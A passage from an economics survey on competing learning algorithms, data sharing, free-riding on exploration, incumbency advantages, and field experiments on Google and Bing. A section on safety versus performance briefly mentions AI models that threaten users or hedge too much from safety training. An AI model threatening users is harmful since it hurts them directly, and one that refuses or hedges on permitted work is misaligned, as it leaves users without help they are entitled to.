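If providers had to pool their data, A could no longer keep users just because it already has many, since a user who switched alone would lose nothing. But pooling creates another problem, because each user would prefer that someone else try an untested option, such as a new café.

Suppose all users are with B, which uses the 4 percent algorithm, and each gets 58.86 points. A never sends its own users to the new café and reads B's results instead. A user who moves to A alone avoids the risk of a bad lunch, learns almost as soon whether the café is good, and gets 58.98 points. Everyone else has the same reason to move, but if they all did, nobody would test the café and each would get 50 points.

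At that point a user would do better with a provider that tested at once, for 56 points. The balance lies where testing at once and waiting for others are worth the same. If y is the chance that none of the other 99 users tests the café on a given day, waiting is worth

60 − 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9y),

which equals 56 when y is 5/6. Each user then has a 0.18 percent chance of being sent to the new café on any day, about a twentieth of what would be best for the group. Everyone gets 56 points, so the hundred users together do no better than one would alone. More users wouldn't help. With a million, each person's chance of testing would shrink in proportion, and the chance that anybody tests on a given day would still be about one in six.

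This is *free-riding*. Bolton and Harris first analysed it in *Strategic Experimentation* (1999), for groups of people who face the same bandit problem and see one another's results. Information is then a public good, and everyone would like others to do the experimenting. They also identified an opposing *encouragement effect*, in which people have more reason to experiment today if doing so may lead others to experiment tomorrow. The café example has no such effect, because there is nothing left to find out after one visit.

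Jagadeesan and colleagues connect the two settings by proving that the providers can both settle on an algorithm exactly when users choosing for themselves would all settle on it. They then apply Bolton and Harris's results for a safe option and a risky one whose noisy rewards reveal only a little on each trial. They construct cases, with and without discounting, in which shared data lead to a single quality level below the N-user optimum. Without discounting, that level is also strictly above the one-user optimum. In that case, a user who followed a lone user's plan for experimenting would still benefit from other people's results along the way, whereas in the café example the lone user's best plan ends after one lunch.

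These results, and the theorem that shared data never push users below the one-user optimum, cover only symmetric equilibria, in which both providers run the same algorithm. Providers might instead divide the work. If A never tested the café and B tested it at once, 99 users would settle at A with 59 points each and one at B with 56, and none of them would want to move. That is nearly ideal for users as a group, but B could win all 100 by cutting its chance of testing to just under 0.18 percent, so this division isn't stable. Whether a stable division of this kind exists in other problems is an open question.

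In the undiscounted case, shared data serves users better than the worst outcome with separate data, but worse than the best. Jagadeesan and colleagues infer that a regulator would do better to leave data separate and steer the market towards its best equilibrium. That comparison slightly favours separate data, because a regulator can order data sharing, but nobody has said how it would steer the market.

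### How far free-riding goes

An algorithm can perform much better by free-riding on another's exploration. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) analyses tests in which one company runs two algorithms side by side and trains both on the combined data. A greedy algorithm running alone has regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. When it is paired with an algorithm that explores, its regret stays below a fixed limit, while the exploring algorithm's regret grows at the same rate as it would alone. The company may then conclude that the greedy algorithm is better and give it to all users, which removes the exploration it relied on.

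Li and colleagues also describe a field experiment on a large recommendation system, in which one group of users got more recently published content. Users in the other group began to consume more recent content too, even though their algorithm hadn't changed, because it was learning from the first group's data. This is good evidence that exploration spills over through shared data. It can't show that rival firms would explore less as a result, since both algorithms belonged to one company.

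A free-rider may not need to see its rival's results. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018) prove in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* that if the rival runs a standard algorithm that learns well, the free-rider only needs to see how often the rival picks each option. They mention paid services that let advertisers track their competitors' online ads, and Jagadeesan and colleagues note that one search engine can send queries to another. So some free-riding is possible even in markets where data are officially separate.

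Seeing choices without results can also have the opposite effect. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) models two players who take turns choosing between a safe option and a risky one. If one player keeps choosing the risky option, it may have worked for them, so the other becomes more willing to try it. As an example, each try of the risky option deducts 1 point, and the option has an even chance of being good, in which case one try in five earns 10 points. With a discount factor of 0.9, the paper's formulas imply that a lone player gives up after five failures. Two players who see each other's results also give up after five in total, although seven would be best for the pair. If they see only each other's choices, and neither randomizes, they make between 7 and 14 attempts before giving up on a bad option. Firms are often in this position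 because they can see that a rival has kept a new feature but not how well it is doing.

Neither player in that model minds if the other does well. In *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation*, Brânzei and Peres (2019) prove that when each player wants to beat the other, both explore less than a lone player would.

The free-riding result also assumes that nobody can punish a free-rider. Each algorithm in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model responds only to data about the options. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, let players respond to one another's behaviour as well, and found equilibria with the ideal amount of exploration. Everyone stops experimenting if anyone shirks, and that threat keeps them all experimenting. This works when evidence builds up gradually and players can react quickly. It fails in cases like the café, where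 one good lunch would send everyone to the new place whether or not they had done their share of the experimenting. Hörner and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment in which people took turns instead, much as the free-riding theory predicts. Millions of strangers on a music service seem even less likely to enforce such an arrangement.

All of this assumes that firms share their data, but they have a reason to refuse, since their data would improve a competitor's product. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) proposes contracts under which firms would gain from sharing, and finds that the gains are largest when the learning task is hard or the firms' data are already similar. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026) identifies conditions under which competition keeps firms from pooling their data even though they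 could.

### Short-sighted users again

Competition makes providers greedy, and it also gives a lone user the best possible algorithm. These two results agree when users don't care about the future, because the greedy algorithm is then the best one. If the office workers count only today's lunch, each expects 5 − 3q points however many others use the app, so the best q is zero. The one-user and N-user optimums are then both 5, and competition achieves this with a greedy algorithm. If tomorrow's lunch counts half as much as today's, the range between the two optimums is 10 to 10.9 points. If it counts 90 percent as much, the range is 56 to 58.9.

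*Competing Bandits* counts the greedy outcome as a failure because it adds up regret over all users. In the previous section's example, about 500 of 1,000 users left satisfied, compared with about 700 if the first user had tested the risky option for everyone. Competition gives each user what they want when they arrive, but this leaves later users worse off. Jagadeesan and colleagues describe this as competition aligning providers with their users, which is accurate if each user comes only once. It is less convincing for an impatient regular customer, who will be back at the same café next month.

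In a large market with shared data, however, even users who care a great deal about future results have almost no reason to accept an experiment today, because they can free-ride on experiments on other users.

### If users could switch midway

Users in this model choose a provider once, for the whole period. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue informally that this restriction makes no difference with shared data if the available algorithms include random mixtures of one another. In that case, a single provider could offer anything a user would get by splitting their time between two.

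With separate data, they leave the question open, partly because it is unclear what users would know when they decided to switch. The café example suggests that planning ahead could matter a lot. Suppose A tests the new café on half its users on the first day, and B never tests it. A user could have a safe lunch through B on the first day and move to A on the second, when A has the result. That is worth 59 points, compared with 57.5 for staying with A throughout. If everyone did this, A would have nobody to test the café on, and free-riding would return even without shared data.

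The plan depends on users knowing when A has finished its test. Users may also remember what they learn, so someone who liked a new café doesn't need an app to recommend it again. A fixed choice describes a year's subscription, or a default search engine that people never change, reasonably well. It fits free services less well, because people can use two at once.

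## A new entrant against an incumbent with more data

The two lunch apps in the previous section started with the same knowledge. A real newcomer often faces an incumbent that has been learning for years. In the simulations with 2,000 users, even a short head start largely decided the contest. Two pairs of economists have studied whether competition can last when every customer improves the incumbent's product. In both models, one provider usually ends up with nearly everyone. The models differ on whether that provider is the one users should want, mainly because only one of them lets providers set prices.

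### How a small lead grows

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, model two providers of a free service, such as a search engine, that earn their money from advertising. The providers take turns to improve their products. If provider 1 leads in quality by Δ, its market share is (1 + Δ)/2, so equal quality splits the market and a lead of 1 wins all of it. Raising quality by x costs

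γx²/2 + αx(1 − D),

where D is the provider's latest market share, γ measures how hard improvement is, and α measures how much user data help. A provider with every user avoids the second term entirely.

Take γ = 1 and α = 0.4, and let the whole market bring in revenue of 1 per turn. A provider that thinks only about the current turn improves its product until a little more quality costs as much as it earns, which gives

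x = 0.5 − 0.4(1 − D).

Suppose provider 1 starts with 60 percent of users and raises its quality by 0.34, which increases its share to 77 percent. Provider 2 now has only 23 percent, so it improves by only 0.19, which brings provider 1 down to 67 percent. Over the next turns provider 1's share goes to 86, 78, 99 and 93 percent, and then to 100. From then on, provider 2 improves by 0.1 on each of its turns and wins back 5 percent of users, and provider 1 matches the improvement and takes them back. Two evenly matched providers would each have improved by 0.3.

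When providers care more about the future, users can end up worse off, because the leader pushes so far ahead that its rival gives up and both stop improving. The leader still collects data, but the only effect is to deter the rival, which knows that the leader could cheaply outdo any attempt to catch up.

In the example, each turn makes any quality advantage 20 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Prüfer and Schottmüller prove a general version for providers that plan ahead. With the same α and γ, both providers can keep some users for 50 turns only if the starting gap lies within a band about 0.02 wide, which is 1 percent of the range in which both have users at the start.

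An entrant has no data. To match an incumbent of quality 1, it would have to spend 0.9, almost the entire market's revenue for one turn. With the incumbent's data, it would spend 0.5. Unless its technology is much better, it also needs more than half of all users immediately, because the incumbent moves next and the market tips towards whoever is ahead. Some entrants with better technology will therefore fail or never launch. The incumbent could buy such a firm and combine its technology with the data, but the resulting monopolist would have no reason to improve. The incumbent could also use its data to enter another market. When Google launched Google Maps, it already had data from many geographical searches, which makers of paper maps lacked.

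These results depend on quality having no ceiling. With a ceiling, the leader would eventually run out of things to learn, and a rival that kept some users could catch up. The results also depend on quality lasting, because the better product loses more when quality declines over time. With the numbers above, the proof covers only products that lose less than about 9.5 percent of their quality per turn.

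Forcing the providers to share data removes the second term of the cost. In the example, both then improve by 0.5 on every turn, and the market stops tipping. Sharing discouraged exploration in the previous section because someone had to risk a bad lunch to produce the data, but here the data are a by-product of ordinary use. The overall effect on welfare is still ambiguous, because two providers now pay for improvements that one might have made. Prüfer and Schottmüller's numerical results favour sharing when user data matter a lot.

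### Buying data with low prices

An entrant that can set prices can also enter the market by selling at a loss until it has learned enough. Hagiu and Wright (2020) build their model around this possibility in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*.

Suppose two navigation apps each cost $10 a year per driver to run. Without data, the incumbent's app is worth $20 a year to a driver and the entrant's is worth $22. A year of data from all drivers raises either app's yearly value to a driver by $10, and further data add nothing. The incumbent already has its data, so its app is now worth $30 a year, while the entrant's is worth $22. Everyone values a dollar next year at 90 cents today.

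If the incumbent charges no more than its costs, drivers are left with $20 of value after paying. The entrant can match that by charging $2 and losing $8 per driver. A year later its app is worth $32, so it can charge $12 and keep every driver. A profit of $2 a year from then on is worth $18 today, which more than covers the $8 loss. The entrant would break even if its app without data were worth $21, $1 more than the incumbent's would be without data.

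Hagiu and Wright prove that the provider that would create more value over the whole future always wins, no matter how much data each starts with. The market still tips, but towards the provider that makes better use of data, even if its rival has more data today.

This result depends mostly on prices. If both apps had to be free, drivers would compare $30 with $22 and keep the app they had. Search engines and free chatbots therefore look more like Prüfer and Schottmüller's market. Even an entrant that can charge needs investors willing to cover its early losses.

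An efficient outcome can also leave users with little. Suppose the entrant's app is worth only $20.50 without data. Winning would earn it 50 cents a year in later years, which is worth $4.50 today, so the lowest price it can charge is $5.50. Drivers would then get $15 of value beyond what they pay, and the incumbent can match that while charging $15, 50% above its costs. If a winner is still learning, its progress can even make users worse off. The loser's prospects fade, so it offers smaller discounts, which lets the winner raise its price by more than its product gains in value.

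### Data about everyone and data about one person

A navigation app learns about traffic from all its drivers, which Hagiu and Wright call *across-user learning*. A smart thermostat mostly learns one household's habits, which they call *within-user learning*. The same provider wins in both cases, but it earns at least as much from across-user learning as from within-user learning, and often far more.

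If a household tried the $20.50 entrant's thermostat for a year, the entrant would learn everything it needed to know about that household. Two well-informed providers would then compete for the household's business, leaving it with $20 a year. The incumbent has to make staying equally attractive, so it charges $10.50. But an entrant would learn almost nothing about traffic from a single driver who left the navigation app, so the incumbent can charge all its drivers $15. As with the lunch apps, the drivers would gain by leaving together but not by leaving alone. Households that look only at this year's bargain, and not at what they would gain later, do no better than the drivers.

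Now suppose a law makes the incumbent hand over its data after one year. The table shows the total value each user gets, minus what they pay, with later years discounted.

| Entrant's product without data | Across-user learning, no sharing | Within-user learning, no sharing | Either kind, with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | $100 | $190 | $190 |
| $20.50 | $150 | $195 | $190.50 |
| $22.00 | $200 | $200 | $192 |

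Sharing data helps drivers a great deal when the entrant is weak, because it makes the entrant a serious rival, but it harms them when the entrant is strong. The $22 entrant would have paid $8 per driver to get its data. If it will receive the data free in a year, it stops discounting and waits, and the incumbent can charge $18 in the meantime. With within-user learning, sharing does harm in a wider range of cases, because competition was already giving users most of the benefit.

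Firms sometimes share data with rivals voluntarily, and this can harm users. *Why Specialist Firms Willingly Give Their Data to Big-Tech Rivals* describes an arrangement in which a specialist gives its data to a large generalist, which then invests and produces less in the specialist's market. Both firms earn more as a result, but consumers are worse off.

Many products learn both about each user and from all their users, which creates an extra obstacle for an entrant. A search engine that knows you is hard to leave even if it is free, so you want to choose the one that other people will use, because their data will improve it. If people expect the incumbent to keep its users, it can keep them even when the entrant would serve them better. A chatbot that remembers its users and trains on their conversations could benefit in the same way.

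Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, nevertheless think that policymakers overestimate this kind of lock-in. Their main reason is that a firm can often buy data or write a better algorithm, whereas a social network has no substitute for people's friends. Data can also stop being scarce. In speech recognition, public datasets and better methods removed most of the value of a firm's own recordings. They warn that privacy rules can protect incumbents, because a rule that slows learning hurts a firm that is catching up much more than one that has finished learning.

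### When safety costs the incumbent performance

An incumbent's size can also be a disadvantage. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) assumes that the public and regulators watch a large AI company more closely than a small one. The large company must therefore train its model partly for safety, which reduces its performance, and a newcomer can match that performance with less data.

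Their model uses linear regression, which is far simpler than a language model but improves with data in a similar pattern. Each provider decides how much of its training data to label for performance and how much for safety. With unlimited data, a provider that gives performance a weight of w ends up with

performance loss = (1 − w)²L and safety loss = w²L,

where L measures how far the two goals conflict. If the permitted safety loss is τ, the incumbent chooses the largest weight that respects it, which is w = √(τ/L). Its performance loss is then

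(√L − √min(L, τ))².

The minimum covers the case where τ is larger than L, so the limit has no effect. With L = 1 and τ = 0.25, the strictest limit the model allows, the incumbent divides its data equally between the goals and has a performance loss of 0.25. More data can't help the incumbent, because it already has an unlimited amount.

An entrant with no safety limit can label everything for performance, so its loss falls towards zero as its data grow. With some finite amount of data, it matches the incumbent's loss of 0.25 and can enter. That amount depends heavily on how strict the incumbent's limit is. Jagadeesan and colleagues use an estimate for language models in which loss scales as the amount of data to the power of −0.34. Ignoring constants, relaxing the incumbent's limit from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the incumbent's performance loss to 0.086, and the entrant then needs 23 times as much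 data. At a limit of 0.81, the entrant needs nearly 13,000 times as much as at 0.25. If the goals conflict so little that the limit has no effect, no finite amount is enough.

An incumbent with a small dataset is less vulnerable to entrants. Lack of data hurts it more than the safety limit does, and an entrant needs about as much data as the incumbent has. In a middle range, if the incumbent's dataset grows 16-fold, the amount of data an entrant needs grows only about 8-fold. Above that range, the entrant's requirement stops growing.

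The benefit to users is less clear. At the moment of entry, the two products perform equally well, but the entrant's safety loss is 1, four times the incumbent's 0.25. Any benefit from switching therefore has to come later, from a lower price or further improvement. The entrant would cut its performance loss by about a fifth if it doubled its data. The incumbent can improve its performance in response only by relaxing its own safety. Jagadeesan and colleagues accept that this kind of entry leads to a race to the bottom on safety.

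Whether this trade hurts users depends on what the safety training prevents. A model that threatens its users harms them directly, while one that gives out dangerous information mostly endangers other people. Some safety training also makes models hedge too much, so users may prefer less of it. The competition model can't show whether users are worse off, because all users in it choose on performance alone.

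The entrant's advantage may not last, either. An entrant that succeeds attracts more attention, and if its safety limit tightened to match the incumbent's, it would need unlimited data to keep up. The paper leaves open whether such an entrant survives.

### Entry into the market for AI models

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) described fierce competition among the leading makers of language models. Since then, the strongest challenge has come from *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. On December 3, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind the best proprietary models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model was three points behind the leader on a widely used index of ability and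 cost 60 percent as much.

Some price differences are much larger. A report by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, includes a web-design test in which the open model GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news article *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a million output tokens (small chunks of text) cost $4.40 with GLM-5.2 and $50 with Claude Fable 5.

Customers are using the new entrants' models. The analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. They say that nobody, by contrast, used DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a stir in January 2025, for economically valuable work. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026) reports that Chinese models handled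 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter in one week of November 2026. OpenRouter gives software developers access to many competing models, so its customers probably switch more readily than most, and its figures aren't market shares for the whole industry.

This is hard to reconcile with a strong data feedback loop. Open-weight developers give up part of the loop, because when another company runs a downloaded model, that company gets the users' conversations. If those conversations mattered as much as user data do in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, open models should be dropping out of competition. Instead, they are a few months behind, probably because language models learn so much from sources other than their own users. The evidence is weaker for personal assistants, since tests of coding or web design don't measure how well a product adapts to the person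 using it. Some of the challengers, such as Amazon and Alibaba, are also large companies with plenty of their own data and money.

Radsch's *Layered Data Layered Power* (2026) argues that feedback loops and control over future data raise barriers to entry in generative AI, using Google's search monopoly as a case study. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that developers can buy training data or get it free. The success of open models supports the Mercatus view on building a capable model. Radsch's concern applies better to services that have detailed data about their users or come bundled with products people already have.

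Entrants may also be able to catch up faster through *distillation*, training a model on another model's answers. This is somewhat like forced data sharing, since the entrant learns from the incumbent's product without first winning the incumbent's users. By the logic of Hagiu and Wright's model, distillation should make a weak entrant a stronger rival and give a strong entrant less reason to pay to attract users. The figures on open models don't show how much of their progress came from distillation.

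They also don't show that lighter safety scrutiny helped. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that entrants face less of it, and cite a 2023 White House order and a Californian bill that set stricter requirements for models trained with the most computing power. California's governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A better example is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users. Open-weight developers have also attracted scrutiny. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Such a ban would have restricted many of the entrants but not the closed incumbents, the reverse of what Jagadeesan and colleagues assume.

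## Google and Bing

Most of the models so far assume that users move to whichever product looks better. Models with a data feedback loop also assume that user data determine which product looks better. Web search is a good market for checking both assumptions. Google has about 90 percent of it worldwide and Microsoft's Bing is a distant second. Both are free, so price can't explain the gap. Google says people prefer its results and a rival is one click away. Antitrust authorities reply that Google pays to be the *default*, the search engine a browser uses unless somebody changes the setting, and that its size brings it data that rivals can't match.

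*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations with a field experiment on American desktop users and with Bing's internal search records.

### Paying people to try Bing

In March and April 2024, 2,354 people from a paid survey panel installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The main analysis covers the 1,461 who had a clear usual search engine and kept the extension for two months. About 96 percent of them used Google. Apart from a small control group, the researchers assigned the Google users at random to one of three groups:

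- The *active-choice* group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and got help setting it.
- The *default-change* group got an offer of $10 to switch their default to Bing for two days. Nobody reminded them to switch back.
- The *paid-trial* group got an offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks. After that they had to choose a default again.

Making people choose between search engines barely changed which one they used. Only 1.2 percent of the 149 Google users in the active-choice group, or about two people, switched to Bing. Because the group was small, the true rate could well be 3 or 4 percent, but even that would be tiny.

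Trying Bing made much more difference than being asked to choose a search engine. Of the Google users offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58 percent switched, and 33 percent of those kept Bing when they had to choose again. People who accept such an offer probably mind Bing less than most, so comparing whole groups is fairer. At the end of the two months, Bing had 22 percent of searches in the paid-trial group, including people who had turned the money down, compared with 2.5 percent in the active-choice group.

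The trial seems to have corrected a mistaken opinion of Bing. After participants had used Bing for two weeks, Google's lead on a five-point scale comparing the two engines was about a third smaller. In an exit survey of people who had stayed with Bing, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected. But respondents could give several reasons, and 57 percent said they had got used to it, which seems to reflect habit more than a corrected opinion.

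Google's users are greedy in the sense used in earlier sections, so those with a low opinion of Bing never try it and never learn whether they are right. In the 2,000-user simulations, the reputations of providers that lost all their users could not change for the same reason. But two thirds of the people who tried Bing went back to Google, so mistaken beliefs explain only part of Google's lead.

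### How closely users pay attention

In the default-change group, 81 percent took the $10. Bing's share among those who switched fell to 66 percent after a week and 46 percent after two months. By then, its share among people who had completed the longer trial was 35 percent, even though they had spent much more time with Bing. Their share was lower because they had to choose again, while the default-change group could keep Bing by doing nothing. Of the people in the default-change group who were still using Bing, 38 percent said they preferred it and 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered. From patterns like these, Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34 percent of users are persistently inattentive and will stay with any default, with a margin of error from 20 to 41 percent.

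An offer of $1 raised Bing's share during the trial to 31 percent, $10 to 64 percent, and $25 only to 74 percent. Many Google users are therefore close to indifferent between the two engines, while about a quarter wouldn't give up Google for two weeks even for $25.

The most direct test of whether users respond to quality was to make Bing worse. For about half of the Google users in the $10 group, the extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results on every page, without telling them. The change worked as intended, reducing clicks on the top result by 15 percentage points. These users rated Bing lower than the others did, but hardly lower than they had rated it at the start. Apparently, they had expected Bing to be about as bad before the trial as it was with its results reversed.

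Yet this cut Bing's later market share by only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9. That estimate is compatible with no effect, but also with a loss of 9 points, or about a quarter of the people who would otherwise have stayed. Google's internal experiments, which the trial court cited in its 2024 antitrust ruling, suggested that much worse results would cost it little revenue. If users respond as weakly as these figures suggest, competition gives a search engine little reason to improve its results, at least over a few months. A reputation for bad results might take longer to drive users away.

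### Market share and user welfare

To estimate what different policies would do, Allcott and colleagues built a model of how people choose a search engine. The share of a browser's users who leave its default engine is

(1 − φ) × S(d − c),

where φ is the fraction who never pay attention, d is how much better the other engine seems, and c is the cost of switching, spread over time. S(x) is the fraction of attentive users who would leave if the other engine's apparent advantage were x. It allows for differences in taste, so some people leave even when the other engine seems worse to most.

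The estimate of c is less than half a cent per two weeks, so the effort of changing a setting hardly matters once somebody thinks of doing it. Before trying Bing, the typical user of Chrome, Google's browser, would need to be paid $3.20 to use it for two weeks, and after trying it, $2.99. The difference is only 21 cents, but it raises the share of attentive Chrome users who would choose Bing from about 3 percent to 18 percent, because so many people are nearly indifferent.

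The next table shows the model's estimates for the US desktop market. *Consumer surplus* is the value that users get from a service beyond what they pay for it.

| Scenario | Google's share | Change in consumer surplus per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 88.9% | – |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Everyone chooses attentively | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| Bing is the default everywhere | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
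| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Everyone is attentive and well informed | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
| Google shares its data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |

Making Bing the default everywhere would raise its market share the most and harm users the most. The 34 percent of Chrome users who never pay attention would stay with Bing, as would 18 percent of the other 66 percent. Bing would then have 46 percent of Chrome users, up from about 1 percent today. Some of the inattentive users strongly prefer Google but would keep using Bing. The researchers cap the value of each person's preference at $25 per two weeks, the highest payment they tested. Raising the cap to $50 increases the estimated loss to about $110 a year.

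This scenario stands in for a ban on the roughly $26 billion a year Google pays for default positions. It probably overstates the effect of a ban, because Google owns Chrome and doesn't have to pay for the default there, and other browser makers might keep Google without payment.

The delayed choice screen raises Bing's market share by about 15 points instead of 39, but it avoids the loss to users because they get to know Bing before they have to choose. It would be awkward to run in practice, and users would gain only six cents a year, because those who end up with Bing were almost indifferent between it and Google to begin with. Correcting everyone's beliefs about Bing, while leaving them as inattentive as they are now, would cut Google's share by 9 points and gain users only 32 cents a year.

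If everyone chose attentively but kept their present beliefs, by contrast, Google's share would barely change, but users would gain an average of $5.47 a year. Nearly all of the gain would go to people who prefer Google but use Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default. The Edge figures are uncertain, because only 65 Bing users took part in the experiment and most of the model's numbers for Edge users come from Chrome users. But the general point that a policy can shift a lot of market share while doing little for users, or help users without making the market less concentrated, doesn't depend on those figures.

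A less concentrated market may bring later benefits through investment and cheaper advertising, but the model includes neither. It also leaves out any response by Google, which could change its design or the number of ads it shows. The experiment covered only desktop browsers, and switching may be harder on phones. Its participants were younger, richer and better educated than American adults in general, and people who answer surveys for money may be unusually willing to change search engines for $10.

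The researchers have ties to both companies. Three of the five have worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has been a litigation consultant for Google and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funds. Bing also supplied the search records. The researchers published their analysis plan before the experiment began, which limited their freedom to pick convenient results.

### What more data would do for search results

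Google's critics argue that Bing could match Google if it had the same data. To test this, Allcott and colleagues sampled 43,991 search terms that nobody had entered on Bing during the previous year and followed each one for a year. They measured quality by the *click-through rate*, the percentage of searches in which the user clicks on the top result.

Simply comparing common and rare searches would be misleading, because common ones are often easy. For example, everyone who types "facebook.com" wants the same page. Following one search term over time avoids this problem but creates another, since people who look up a news story on the first day may click more than those who check a detail a month later. The researchers therefore counted only improvement from changes in which page Bing ranked first. They had to assume that data affect clicks only through the results Bing shows, and they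 call this part more speculative than the rest.

The researchers found that search quality rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of searches, so each doubling of searches improves quality by about the same amount. With Google's data, Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent.

By a rough calculation, this would hardly affect market shares. Reversing Bing's results cut its click-through rate by about 15 points and its share among people who had tried it by about 3.4 points. At the same ratio, a 1.3-point gain in the click-through rate would add 0.3 points of market share in that group. Even if the drop in share was really 9 points, the edge of the margin of error, the gain would be less than a point. Most Google users have never tried Bing and wouldn't notice the improvement.

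An experiment with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, seems to contradict this (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025, *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*). (One of the researchers, Jens Prüfer, also developed the model with Schottmüller that implies search markets tip.) In April 2020, Cliqz ran the same 5,000 queries through the same algorithm and index of web pages, changing only how much past click data the algorithm could use. Assessors then scored Cliqz's, Google's and Bing's results for 493 of the queries without knowing which engine had produced them.

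For common queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20 percent of its data, and they were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, they were much worse but were still improving when Cliqz used all its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for common ones. Rare queries, which people in the Cliqz data entered about once a week, made up 74 percent of all searches.

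Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, partly because a real firm with less data would also have trained a worse algorithm. But their experiment may overstate how much a cut in data worsens results for rare queries. To simulate having half the data, they halved the number of past clicks on each link and rounded down, so a link with a single click lost it. A random half of the data would have kept about half of those single clicks. The overstatement is probably not large enough to explain the whole gap between Cliqz and Google.

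### How far the two studies conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference in size between the search engines. Cliqz was tiny, while Bing has about 11 percent of American desktop searches. Allcott and colleagues estimate a logarithmic curve on which a query's click-through rate rises by about 6 percentage points between its first search and its 5,000th. Unlike Cliqz, Bing has already had most of that gain on many queries.

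A query that is rare on a small search engine may be common on Google, so the 74 percent figure partly reflects how little data Cliqz had. At Bing, queries with fewer than 100 searches in a year made up about 39 percent of searches. That share is still large, which helps explain why extra data keep improving Bing's results.

So the findings on quality fit together fairly well, but the conclusions about policy don't. Klein and colleagues call data sharing necessary for competition in search, though probably not sufficient. That could be true even if sharing data had no effect by itself. But in the model by Allcott and colleagues, Google's data would raise Bing's market share by only about a tenth of a percentage point, even if every user were attentive and well informed. A lack of data therefore doesn't seem to be what holds Bing back. It might hold back a new engine, but the model can't estimate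 that because it includes only two established providers. The claim that data sharing is necessary also goes further than the evidence from the Cliqz experiment, which shows that data helped one small engine but not that every engine needs Google's data to succeed.

Microsoft built the technology behind ChatGPT into Bing in February 2023, but global market shares had hardly moved by September 2024. Klein and colleagues suggest that even a very large investment in the algorithm couldn't make up for Google's other advantages. A simpler explanation, based on the American experiment, is that people who never use Bing had no chance to notice that it had changed.

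### Borrowing the leader's suggestions

A much larger experiment, reported in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026), tested what happens when a small provider loses access to a market leader's search suggestions. It involved a Chinese technology company whose app suggests ways to complete a search as the user types. The company paid the country's leading search engine for extra suggestions and ranked them together with its own. For 108 days in 2021, half of about 2.4 million users saw only the company's own suggestions.

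Clicks on the suggestions fell by 4.6 percent, so a list that used to attract 200 clicks would attract about 191. The drop also meant a little under 1 percent fewer clicks on the top search result. An earlier version of the study, *The Value of External Data for Digital Platforms* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2023), found losses on both mainstream and niche topics but no significant change in how much people used the suggestions overall. Users clicked less but didn't leave, which is in line with the weak response to Bing's reversed results.

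The damage also faded, with clicks 8 to 9 percent lower in the first three weeks but about 4 percent lower in the last three or four. The loss was smaller for queries on which the company had collected more searches of its own. Lei and colleagues cautiously infer that relying on the leader had slowed the company's own learning. This resembles the free-riding in the lunch-app example, but here the company collected less useful data because its users were clicking on another firm's suggestions, not because it had decided to leave the experimenting to somebody else.

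The leader supplied a finished list of suggestions, so the experiment can't separate the value of its data from the value of its algorithm. A rival that received raw click records would have to build its own algorithm and might learn more by doing so.

### Orders to share data

American and European authorities have both ordered Google to share search data, and neither based its order on an estimate of how many users would switch as a result. In the United States, a federal court ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and it decided on remedies in September 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, Google must give "Qualified Competitors" some data from its index of web pages and some on how users interact with its results. It does not have to share advertising data.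 To qualify, firms must show that they will use the data to compete with Google in search or AI, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. Google must also supply rivals with search results and text ads. This arrangement is much like the Chinese company's and raises the same worry about dependence.

The court refused to make Google sell Chrome, to require choice screens or to ban all payments for default positions. It reasoned that a ban on payments would force Google's partners to keep Google as the default without being paid or accept less money from another engine. The lost income might slow innovation, hurt small browser makers and raise the price of phones. The estimates for Bing suggest that the court was right that choice screens would do little, but that the data sharing it ordered would do even less. The court still allowed the payments that keep many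 people from ever trying another engine.

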